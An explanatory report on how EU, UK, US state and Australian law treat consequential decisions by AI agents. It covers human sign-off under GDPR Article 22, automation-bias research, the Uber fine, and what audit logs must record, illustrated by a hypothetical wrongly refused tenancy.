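# Audit trails, disclosure labels and appeals for consequential decisions made by AI agents

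## What counts as a consequential decision by an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and acts on other systems or people. Businesses and public bodies use agents to answer customers, sort applications, move money, suspend accounts and file reports. Much of this work is routine, but some of it determines whether a person gets a job, a loan or a home. That person may not know that a machine acted, why it acted, or how to get the result changed. Lawmakers have responded by requiring audit trails (lasting records from which someone else can reconstruct what the agent did, in what context and on whose authority), disclosure to people that a machine is involved, and appeals to a human who can change the outcome. Most of these requirements apply only to decisions that are serious enough, and the laws set that threshold differently.

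Automated decisions about people are much older than AI agents. Lenders, for example, have used scoring models for decades. A scoring model takes a fixed set of inputs, such as income, existing debts and payment history, and returns a number. A person then makes the decision, or the lender applies a simple cut-off. Reconstructing the decision requires the inputs, the model version, the score and the cut-off.

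An agent works in a loop. The organisation using it sets a goal in words, and a language model picks a first step. This is often a tool call, which is a single request to outside software, such as a database query, a payment or an email. The software returns a result, the model uses it to pick the next step, and the loop continues until the model treats the task as finished. Nobody fixes the sequence beforehand, so two applications with similar facts can go through different steps. An agent can also delegate part of the job to another agent, which a different company may run, and build on the result. The last tool call can itself be the decision, such as closing an account or sending an email, and the person affected may never have used the agent.

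### A refused tenancy

In a hypothetical case, a letting agency buys an AI agent from a software company and uses it to process applications for flats. When a tenant applies, the agent reads the tenant's bank statements and obtains a credit score through a tool call. In the process, it attributes another person's debt to the tenant. It then refuses the application and emails the tenant to say so. No human looks at the application before the refusal goes out.

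The software company here is the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The letting agency is the deployer, meaning whoever uses the system professionally under its own authority. The tenant is the affected person, whose money, work, home, health, liberty or reputation the decision changes. "Provider" and "deployer" are terms from the EU's AI Act. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a state law on automated decisions, uses "developer" instead of "provider".

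The software company probably built its agent on a general-purpose model from an AI laboratory, and may have bought the component that reads bank statements from a third firm. Under the Colorado law, a firm that designs or markets a component for such a system is also a developer, unless someone else built the component in without the firm's actual knowledge. The law does not cover a general chatbot if nobody markets or configures it for consequential decisions and its acceptable use policy forbids using it for them. A letting agency that builds an agent purely for its own use is only a deployer.

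### Four ways of drawing the line

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions, meaning those made without meaningful human involvement, if they have legal effects for a person or "similarly significantly" affect them. The regulation defines neither kind of effect, but its recitals give the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 count the cancellation of a contract as a legal effect. The UK kept the same test of significance when it rewrote Article 22 as Articles 22A to 22D, but it changed the default. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) describes the new regime as permission with safeguards, unless the decision involves special category data such as health or ethnicity. Australia's Privacy Principle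 1.7 similarly covers decisions that could reasonably be expected to significantly affect a person's rights or interests.

Annex III of the AI Act instead lists uses, and a system on the list is "high-risk" because of its intended purpose, regardless of its effect on any particular person. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists the eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education and vocational training, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. Within essential services, point 5(b) covers systems meant to "evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems, including, according to William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, those that perform a narrow procedural task or improve the result of a finished human activity. Systems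 that profile people cannot be exempted.

Colorado's law covers a "decision, determination, or action" about a consumer that relates to their access, eligibility, selection or pay in one of seven domains: education, employment, the lease or purchase of a home, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. It also covers prices and terms harsh enough to exclude a person, so it could apply to an agent that offered the tenant the flat only if they paid a year's rent in advance. The technology must "materially influence" the decision, meaning that its output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome.

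The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) define a "significant decision" as one that results in the provision or denial of financial or lending services, housing, education, employment or contracting opportunities, or health care. Unlike Colorado's list, California's omits insurance and public benefits. The rules bind only a "business" as defined by the state's privacy statute, which sets thresholds for revenue and the amount of personal data handled, and many small letting agencies will fall below them.

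The four laws also differ on human involvement. A decision falls outside Article 22 and California's rules if a person is genuinely involved in making it. Under the AI Act, such involvement does not change a system's high-risk status, as Addleshaw Goddard notes, citing the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026. For Colorado, the law firm ZwillGen thinks a deployer might fall outside the law if a reviewer weighs every output independently, but expects the answer to depend on how the review works in practice.

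Under these definitions, the refused tenancy clearly qualifies in Colorado and, if the agency is large enough, in California, because both lists include housing. The GDPR should cover it too. The tenant had no contract to lose, so the refusal would have to qualify as a decision that "similarly significantly" affects them, but the refusal of a home is hard to call insignificant. The AI Act is less clear because Annex III does not list private renting. Point 5(b) plainly covers the system that produces the credit score. An agent that reads bank statements to judge whether somebody can pay the rent closely resembles an evaluation of creditworthiness, but a provider could argue that rent is not credit.

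### Harder examples

If a shop's agent refuses a £40 refund, none of the lists covers the decision. Colorado's law expressly excludes routine matters such as customer service triage where they do not affect access to a covered domain, and neither Annex III nor the California regulations mention retail purchases. The GDPR does not seem to cover the refusal either. Read very literally, it could cover any refusal of a contractual refund as a decision with a legal effect, but "similarly" only makes sense if the legal effects in question are themselves serious. If the sum were £4,000 and the customer had no savings, the GDPR may well apply, while the lists still would not. The main attraction of an effect test is that it can take account of such differences, but a deployer often cannot tell in advance which decisions it will cover.

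Whether a cancelled flight counts as a consequential decision depends largely on who is affected and why. An airline that grounds a whole aircraft for bad weather has not made a decision about any passenger based on personal data. If its agent cancels one passenger's booking because the payment looked suspicious, it has ended a contract, which the data protection authorities give as an example of a legal effect. However, travel is on none of the lists, and in Colorado the airline could also rely on the law's exclusion for activities relating to fraud prevention technology.

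Rejecting a job application counts as a consequential decision under all four sets of rules. Employment is in Annex III and on both American lists, and online recruitment is one of the GDPR's two examples. The rules differ on cases close to hiring, such as when a delivery company's agent suspends a self-employed courier. California's definition appears to apply, since it includes independent contracting and lists suspension and termination. Annex III extends to ending work-related contracts. Colorado's employment domain requires work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, so it probably excludes the courier, even if the account provided all of the courier's income.

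Of the four examples, the false police report may do the most harm, and the definitions handle it least well. A shop's agent wrongly matches a customer to an earlier theft and files a report, and officers arrive at the customer's door. Annex III covers certain systems used by law enforcement bodies or on their behalf, so it does not cover a shop acting for itself. Colorado's wording includes an "action", but only within the seven domains, and the fraud prevention exclusion may apply again. California's list includes nothing similar. Under the GDPR, one can argue that filing the report is itself a decision with a significant effect, but the shop would reply that it only passed on information and that the police decided what to do with it. Other law still applies, including defamation and the GDPR's general requirement that personal data be accurate, but the special protections for automated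 decisions may not.

That reply points to a more general difficulty with agents, which is identifying the step at which the decision is made. The letting agency's agent chose which statements to read, what to query and whether to accept the match between the tenant and the debt. The law is mainly concerned with the refusal, but the error came earlier. A provider could also split the work among several agents, one to sort documents, another to match records and a third to draft the reply, and describe each as clerical. The rules give this some support. The law firm ADVANT Nctm reports that the Commission's draft guidelines give document classification as an example of preparatory work that can pass the Article 6(3) filter, and Colorado excludes tools that merely summarise or organise information for human review. Both exclusions have limits that ought to prevent a provider from avoiding the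 rules this way here. Colorado's does not cover a system that produces an inference that materially influences the outcome, such as "this debt belongs to this tenant". Still, a deployer's lawyer would probably point out that the matching step is also a kind of identity check, and that Colorado lists identity verification under fraud prevention.

### Why record, disclosure and appeal need one another

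Suppose the agency tells the tenant only about the refusal. Landlords often turn applicants down for ordinary reasons, so the tenant applies for another flat, where another agent may pick up the same debt. The letting agency may have a perfect log of the mistake, but nobody has a reason to open it because the tenant can't contest a decision they don't know about.

Suppose the email discloses that an AI system made the decision and offers a review. The tenant asks for one but has never heard of the debt, and so can only say that the refusal must be wrong. If the reviewer opens the file and finds only a low score and the word "declined", the refusal will look reasonable, because nobody recorded the step where the mistake happened. Running the agent again is a poor substitute for that record, because the agent may take different steps and the credit data may have changed. If the file contains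 the debt entry and the details the agent used to match it to the tenant, the reviewer can compare those details with the tenant's own and may see within minutes that the debt belongs to somebody else.

The agency needs the appeal almost as much as the tenant does. Unless somebody complains, the agency can't tell a wrong refusal from a right one, because a tenant who never moves in never gets the chance to pay the rent on time.

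### The main instruments and their dates

| Instrument | What it covers | Status on 5 December 2026 | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | In force | 25 May 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | In force | 5 February 2026 |
| AI Act, transparency duties (EU) | Contact with AI systems; AI-generated content | In force, with a short extension for older generative systems | 2 August 2026 |
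| Privacy Principle 1.7 (Australia) | Computer programs in decisions that could significantly affect rights or interests | Enacted, not yet applicable | 10 December 2026 |
| Regulations on automated decision-making technology (California) | Significant decisions in five areas | In force, compliance not yet due | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 26-189 (Colorado) | Consequential decisions in seven domains | Signed 14 May 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
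| AI Act, high-risk duties for Annex III systems (EU) | Listed uses in eight areas | Postponed | 2 December 2027 |

Older guides are most likely to be out of date on the last row. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Its recitals cite late technical standards and the slow creation of national supervisory bodies as reasons. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III duties were due to apply.

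The delay is longer for systems already in use. High-risk systems on the market before the new date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the software company sold the letting agency's agent in 2026 and doesn't change its design, the high-risk duties might never apply to it, even if it is high-risk. The Omnibus left most of the transparency duties unchanged, as the law firm Steptoe points out, but providers of generative systems already on the market by 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output.

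In the UK, *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* (2026) brought provisions into force on 5 February 2026, and a table by the law firm Magrath lists the section on automated decisions among them. California's regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have another year to comply with the part on automated decisions, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

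Colorado's start date is the least certain. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a pending legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay the law. The state's attorney general must also adopt rules on notices and human review by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect. The law covers only decisions made on or after that day, so if an AI agent rejects a tenant in Denver on 31 December 2026, the tenant would have to rely on older law, such as the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act.

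## When a human sign-off makes a decision human

Suppose the letting agency's AI agent drafts each refusal, and an employee clicks "approve" before the email goes out to the tenant. If that click counts as human involvement, the tenant loses the protections that Article 22 of the GDPR attaches to solely automated decisions, including the right to human intervention afterwards. If it doesn't count, the agency must show that the law allowed it to automate the decision. The click may take two seconds, and the tenant can't tell whether the employee read anything first.

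### Article 22, element by element

Article 22(1) has three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be "based solely on automated processing, including profiling", and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, as the refusal of a home probably does. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate somebody, for example to predict their reliability or economic situation. An agent that reads bank statements to judge whether a tenant will pay the rent is therefore profiling that tenant.

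Most disputes are about the word "solely". The GDPR's recruitment example is limited to practices "without any human intervention", but the EU's data protection authorities, in their 2018 guidelines, rejected a literal reading that would count a single click as intervention. According to *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London councils, the guidelines require more than a token gesture, from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The report also lists the controls that persuaded an Austrian court that a process was not solely automated. The organisation trained its advisers to make their own assessments, had people routinely scrutinise results, kept records and discussed outcomes with the people concerned, who could also get an independent review.

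Article 22(2) permits a solely automated decision if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. The letting agency would probably rely on the contract exception, but the necessity test is strict. The 2018 guidelines give the example of an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post, who can't practically produce a shortlist without automated sifting. Staff at an agency with thirty applications for a flat could read them all. Consent is not much easier to rely on, because under the GDPR it must be free, and a tenant who has to agree before the agency will consider them has little choice.

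In its SCHUFA judgment, *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) called Article 22(1) a "prohibition in principle" that the individual does not need to invoke. The court agreed with the data protection authorities that the article prohibits these decisions unless an exception applies. Lawyers had long disagreed about this because the article gives people a "right not to be subject to" such decisions, which could mean that a company may automate until somebody objects. Under that reading, a tenant who didn't know that an agent had refused them would be unable to object.

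The European Commission later tried to change this reading (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). Its November 2025 proposal would also let a company use the contract exception even where a human could have taken the decision, which would remove the main obstacle for the letting agency. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU announced that it had agreed its own position on simplifying data protection rules (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The prohibition remains in force until an amendment takes effect.

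### When a score is already a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores. A lender refused a loan to a consumer, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% (Nathan Genicot, *To Score Is to Decide*, Verfassungsblog, 2023) and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only passed on information and that its customers made the decisions, as the shop in the earlier example might say about its report to the police.

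The CJEU rejected that argument. It held that "decision" is broad enough to include the calculation of a score, and that the calculation was automated profiling. On the third condition, it relied on the referring German court's finding that a low score led the bank to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. Where a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself a decision under Article 22.

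The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything. The bank would have to explain the decision to her but could not, because it generally doesn't know how the score was calculated.

The judgment matters for human sign-off mainly because the Court looked for automation in how SCHUFA produced the score and did not ask whether a bank clerk had signed the refusal. So the score still falls under Article 22 if an employee at the letting agency turns away everybody with a low score. The credit agency would still need one of the three exceptions, and the tenant could demand an explanation from it.

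The test is harder to apply to agents. A bank with a fixed cut-off draws on a score to the same extent every time, but an agent may treat the score as decisive for one applicant and barely use it for the next. Somebody would have to check how often a low score led to refusal in the agent's past decisions. Genicot saw a version of this problem in the judgment itself. The same score can be a decision when one customer buys it and only information when another does, yet the credit agency must inform people before it knows which it will be.

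It is also unclear how far the reasoning extends beyond credit agencies. In the hypothetical case, the damaging output may be the agent's inference that another person's debt belongs to the tenant, rather than the score. If an employee accepts such inferences almost every time, the inference can reasonably be called the decision. However, SCHUFA was a "controller", meaning that it decided for itself why and how to process the data. A software company that only runs the agent on the letting agency's instructions is a "processor", and Article 22's duties would fall on the agency. The gap that troubled the Court is smaller in that situation, because the agency is responsible for the whole process and can require its supplier to explain it.

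### The Uber fine

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest GDPR penalty for automated decisions. According to the AP, Uber had no human in the process. The only larger GDPR fine is Ireland's €1.2 billion fine on Meta for transferring data to the United States.

The case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, took a collective complaint from Uber drivers to the French regulator, the CNIL. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) reports 171 complainants in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch regulator, the AP, took over the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The AP examined incidents between 2018 and 2022.

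The AP found that Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated them when low ratings persisted. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were inactive. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the breach to the "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the decisions. According to the EDPB's summary, Uber has since stopped the violations.

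Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. According to a Reuters report by Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. It called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. But Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, reports that Uber "no longer" permanently deactivated drivers through automated systems alone, which would imply that it once had. The appeal may settle which account is right.

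The figure of 126 only partly measures the scale of the case, because it covers one year of the period and only deactivations for low ratings. It leaves out every driver whom the software suspended for suspected fraud. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the AP has not published a total. The size of the fine mostly reflects the size of the company. The GDPR caps such fines at 4% of worldwide turnover, and Rijo calculates that this one is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover of €44.5 billion.

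Uber also told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and a chance to dispute suspensions. That may not help Uber for the period in question, because the AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have looked at these decisions "first". A review that starts after the driver has lost access to work is a safeguard, but it doesn't make the original suspension a human decision. The case leaves open how much a reviewer must do before a suspension, because Uber had no such reviewer, according to the AP's findings.

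### Other places to draw the line

In the UK, Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". According to Shoosmiths, anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, whether the decision was reached by profiling, and ministers can specify what counts as meaningful. Shoosmiths thinks organisations have lost their incentive to build a human into the process now that the UK permits most solely automated decisions, but that seems overstated. The safeguards still apply only to solely automated decisions, so a company that would rather not handle appeals can still gain from having somebody sign. The older restrictions also still apply to special category data. A bank statement may show payments to a trade union, a church or a clinic, and an agent that relied on those entries could make the letting agency subject to those restrictions again.

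*Human review*, from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), recommends that reviewers have suitable training, independence, a manageable caseload and enough seniority to influence decisions, so that their input is meaningful. It also recommends that organisations log each time a reviewer overrides the AI, with reasons. A log with almost no overrides could mean either that the system is nearly always right or that nobody is checking it. An organisation could find out which by using the ICO's more unusual suggestion, "mystery shopping", in which it gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to test whether their input is meaningful.

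California's privacy regulations contain the most concrete definition of human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. Colorado's law has no such definition because its "materially influence" test does not depend on the reviewer, so the law can still cover a decision that a person genuinely made.

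California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, adds a separate rule for workers from 1 July 2027. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone. Unlike Article 22, it has no exception for consent or contractual necessity. An employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a human corroborate the decision, though the law doesn't define "primarily". If the human can't corroborate the decision, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output.

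The law is weak on what a human reviewer may use as corroboration. An earlier version required the reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation", according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. The final law accepts "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output", where ADS stands for automated decision system. If a warehouse scanner wrongly records a worker as idle for forty minutes, a supervisor could therefore confirm the dismissal by checking the same scanner's log. The law partly compensates by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that an employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it complied with the law. The penalty is $500 per violation, and workers can't bring their own lawsuits, as the law professor Robin Feldman points out in a quote in SmarterArticles'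 *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026).

The table shows the result of each test for two employees, one who approves everything without reading it and one who studies the file and is free to disagree. SB 947 does not cover tenants, so the example in its row is a dismissal from a job.

| Rule | Employee approves unread | Employee studies the file |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Still solely automated | Outside, although a score that the employee draws strongly on may be a decision in itself |
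| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Still solely automated | Outside, though heavy profiling counts against this |
| California privacy regulations | Still covered | Outside, if the employee can interpret the output |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Covered | Probably covered if the output affected the result |
| California SB 947 | Employer breaks the law | Lawful if the employee corroborates the output |

### Whether reviewers add judgment

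All of these rules except Colorado's assume that a competent person with time and authority will notice when the machine is wrong. But a person with the power to intervene may not use it. According to SmarterArticles, a lawyer for Amazon wrote in 2018 that the company's productivity system generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". Amazon replied that supervisors could override it. The Baltimore warehouse in question fired about 300 of its roughly 2,500 full-time workers for inefficiency in a little over a year. The published account doesn't include how often supervisors used the override, which would be a more useful number.

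Psychologists call the tendency to defer to a machine automation bias. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested it in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), which gave 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany AI recommendations for hiring and lending decisions. Some received advice from a system that discriminated by gender, others from one designed to be fair. The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Incentives may therefore be part of the problem, as may the lack of guidance on when to overrule the system.

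In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim, Gueorguieva and colleagues at the University of Washington found an even stronger effect when they asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations from résumés of similar quality. Without AI, or with an AI that had no racial preference, participants chose white, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, participants did too, in up to 90% of cases. Some followed the recommendations even though they thought them poor or unimportant. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations were 13% more likely to pick candidates who didn't fit the usual stereotypes, but most of the effect remained.

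This result may not apply to the refused tenant, partly because the participants were not real recruiters and faced no consequences. More fundamentally, the résumés were about equally good, so no single recommendation looked wrong, and a reviewer who sees one case at a time can hardly be expected to find a bias that is visible only across many choices. In the tenant's case, anyone who compares the records can see that the name, address or date of birth on the debt doesn't match the tenant's.

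*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) supports this distinction with evidence from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate, and a technical fault caused the system to show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. They could hear the allegation and look up the family's records themselves, so they had other information to check the score against.

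A larger body of work suggests that this independent knowledge matters a lot. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. The combination tended to help when people alone were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when they were worse. An employee at the letting agency is probably worse than a good model at predicting arrears from six months of transactions but better at telephoning a previous landlord, so a sensible review would give the employee that second task.

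Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, which SmarterArticles cites, found that people become complacent about automation when several tasks compete for their attention. This complacency affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not overcome it. These findings support the ICO's advice on caseloads more than its advice on training.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, draws a more radical conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make matters worse by legitimising systems that nobody should have adopted. Agencies and vendors that would struggle to defend a faulty algorithm on its merits can point to the official who has the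 final say. When something goes wrong, the official takes the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish has called this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

Green would place the burden on the institution instead. Before adopting an algorithm, a public body would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

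One could reply that the evidence is not bleak enough to support Green's first claim. The Allegheny staff did catch errors, and they had other information and could depart from the score, both of which the better legal tests now require. But this evidence supports oversight only where somebody has shown that it works, which is close to what Green proposes.

Another reply is that catching errors is not the only reason to involve a person. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price distinguish several roles for a human, including giving reasons, respecting the dignity of the person affected, slowing a process down and taking responsibility. A tenant may reasonably want a person to consider their application even if that person is no more accurate than the agent. This helps explain why people value human decisions, but it is a weak defence of sign-off by an employee who just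 clicks "approve", since that employee performs none of these roles except perhaps taking the blame.

The most practical objection is that Green's alternative was designed for government. A city council can hold a public consultation before it buys an algorithm, but a letting agency with eight staff won't. If lawmakers dropped the human involvement test for private companies without replacing it, many would automate their decisions fully. I find Green's second claim more persuasive as a criticism of how the threshold works than as a case against review. Under Article 22, adding a person removes the tenant's other protections, even though the evidence suggests that the person often changes nothing. Colorado's approach avoids most of this problem, since a deployer gains little by adding a person who only approves the system's decisions.

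### Review that tapers off

Utah is testing a system of oversight in which human involvement declines as the AI builds up a record. In October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The system can prescribe only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

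This staged approach uses physicians' attention when they have the most to learn, and it allows for them reading less carefully after thousands of similar prescriptions. If they find no mistakes in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. After 500 prescriptions without a mistake, the upper limit falls to about 0.6%. Both figures assume that the physicians notice every mistake, that later patients resemble the early ones and that nobody changes the model.

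An error rate of 3% may be tolerable for a cream that a patient can stop using. It is harder to accept for housing, where a letting agency that processes 2,000 applications a year could wrongly turn away 60 people. If a European agency copied the Utah scheme, its first 100 refusals could count as human decisions, provided that the reviewer really considered them. From the 101st onwards, nobody would review a refusal until after the tenant had received the email, so these refusals would be solely automated and the agency would need an exception under Article 22(2).

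## What an agent's record must contain

A reviewer can check only what the agent recorded, whether the review happens before or after a refusal is sent. In the hypothetical tenancy case, that means the debt and the details the agent used to link it to the tenant. Nearly all software keeps records, but mostly for its developers and operators, who have different questions from the tenant's.

A debugging log helps a developer find out why a program failed. It holds error messages and technical details, and developers often delete it after a few weeks. A monitoring feed shows an operator how the system is running, such as how many applications it processes per hour and what share it refuses. It consists mostly of totals, so it might show that refusals doubled on Tuesday but not why the agent refused anyone. An audit trail records individual decisions, and it must be detailed enough to satisfy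 an outsider who doesn't trust the agency.

A system can have plenty of ordinary logging and no audit trail. Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, examined ZeroClaw, an open-source framework for building agents. Of its 200 source files, 68 wrote ordinary log messages and 21 dealt with telemetry or metrics, but the framework had no structured trail of the agent's actions. Those 68 files bypassed the framework's shared component for reporting events in a standard form. This is only one framework, and Yu was proposing a programming technique to supply the missing trail.

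### What the law requires

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* page gives three purposes for these logs: identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor the system after selling it, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. Helping an affected person contest a decision is not among them. A provider could log enough to notice rising errors across thousands of applications but not enough to explain one refusal. The article does require traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", which arguably means that a system for judging individuals must record each judgment, but no court has yet considered the point.

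Two other articles set how long providers and deployers must keep the logs. *Article 19 Automatically generated logs*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers providers, and paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* page covers deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them with the documentation that financial services law already requires. These duties apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027.

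Both duties cover only logs that the company itself controls. If the agent runs on the software company's servers, the letting agency may hold only a copy of the email and have no logs to keep. An agency that wants to be able to answer an appeal should therefore secure access to the logs in its contract. Six months may also be too short a time to keep them, because a tenant may first hear of the debt a year later, when another landlord mentions it.

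American retention periods depend mostly on the kind of decision. Regulation B, which implements the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to keep a consumer's application, and the recorded information used to evaluate it, for 25 months after telling the applicant the result. Federal employment rules require private employers to keep job applications and other hiring records for one year, or longer if somebody files a discrimination charge. California's civil rights regulations require employers to keep such records for four years, and since October 2025 have expressly covered data from automated decision systems. California's privacy regulations require businesses to keep records of consumers' requests and the responses for 24 months, which would cover correspondence about an automated decision but not the agent's own log.

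Regulation B shows a weakness in rules of this kind, because it requires lenders to keep the records they make but doesn't require them to record each step an agent takes. The credit and employment rules also don't cover a letting agency's decisions about tenants. An American agency would still be unwise to delete its logs after six months, because a tenant can sue under the Fair Credit Reporting Act within two years of discovering a violation and up to five years after it occurred.

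### What Article 12 leaves open

Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not prescribe a log format or cryptography. It gives a detailed list of fields only for remote biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition in a public square. Under paragraph 3, those systems must record when each use started and ended, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act has no equivalent rule for an agent that links a debt to a tenant.

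Vendors often describe Article 12 of the EU AI Act as more specific than it is. *Logging Obligation (Article 12 EU AI Act)*, a page by a compliance firm, lists four items as mandatory under Article 12(2): the activation time, a reference to the input database, the identity of human reviewers and the system's configuration. The first three resemble items in paragraph 3's biometric list, and the fourth is nowhere in the article. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a log format proposed by the company CyberSecAI, claims that Article 12(2) requires logging to conform to recognised standards or common specifications, but the paragraph contains no such requirement. Under the Act, a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply, but it may comply in other ways.

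The relevant standards are also unfinished. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and that a European one, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment. The international standard is meant to provide common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use alongside a risk management system, according to the abstract of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. The European standards bodies plan to publish their own standard on 30 May 2027 and the European version of the international one on 14 June 2027, according to CEN-CENELEC's entries for *prEN 18229-1* and *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025).

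That would leave providers about six months before the high-risk duties begin. The dates may well slip, since prEN 18229-1 went out for comment more than 15 months after its due date. The Commission must also write guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15 and, under the July amendment to the Act, Article 26. Those guidelines could give more detail on what a log should contain.

### Five things an audit has to establish

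Since the law doesn't specify the fields, a provider needs some other way to choose them. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, start from the result that an auditor needs. They write it as a verdict with five parts:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action under audit, c is its context, ν is whether the action complied with a stated policy, r is the person or component responsible, and σ is whatever protects the record from alteration. Each part requires the system to have a particular property, which the paper calls a dimension of auditability.

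| Part | Dimension | Question in the tenancy case |
|---|---|---|
| s | Action recoverability | Which records did the agent retrieve, and what did it do with them? |
| c | Lifecycle coverage | Did it retry a search, or ask anyone for approval? |
| ν | Policy checkability | Did it follow the agency's rules for matching debts? |
| r | Responsibility attribution | Did the agent, the credit agency or another supplier cause the error? |
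| σ | Evidence integrity | Could somebody have edited the log after the tenant complained? |

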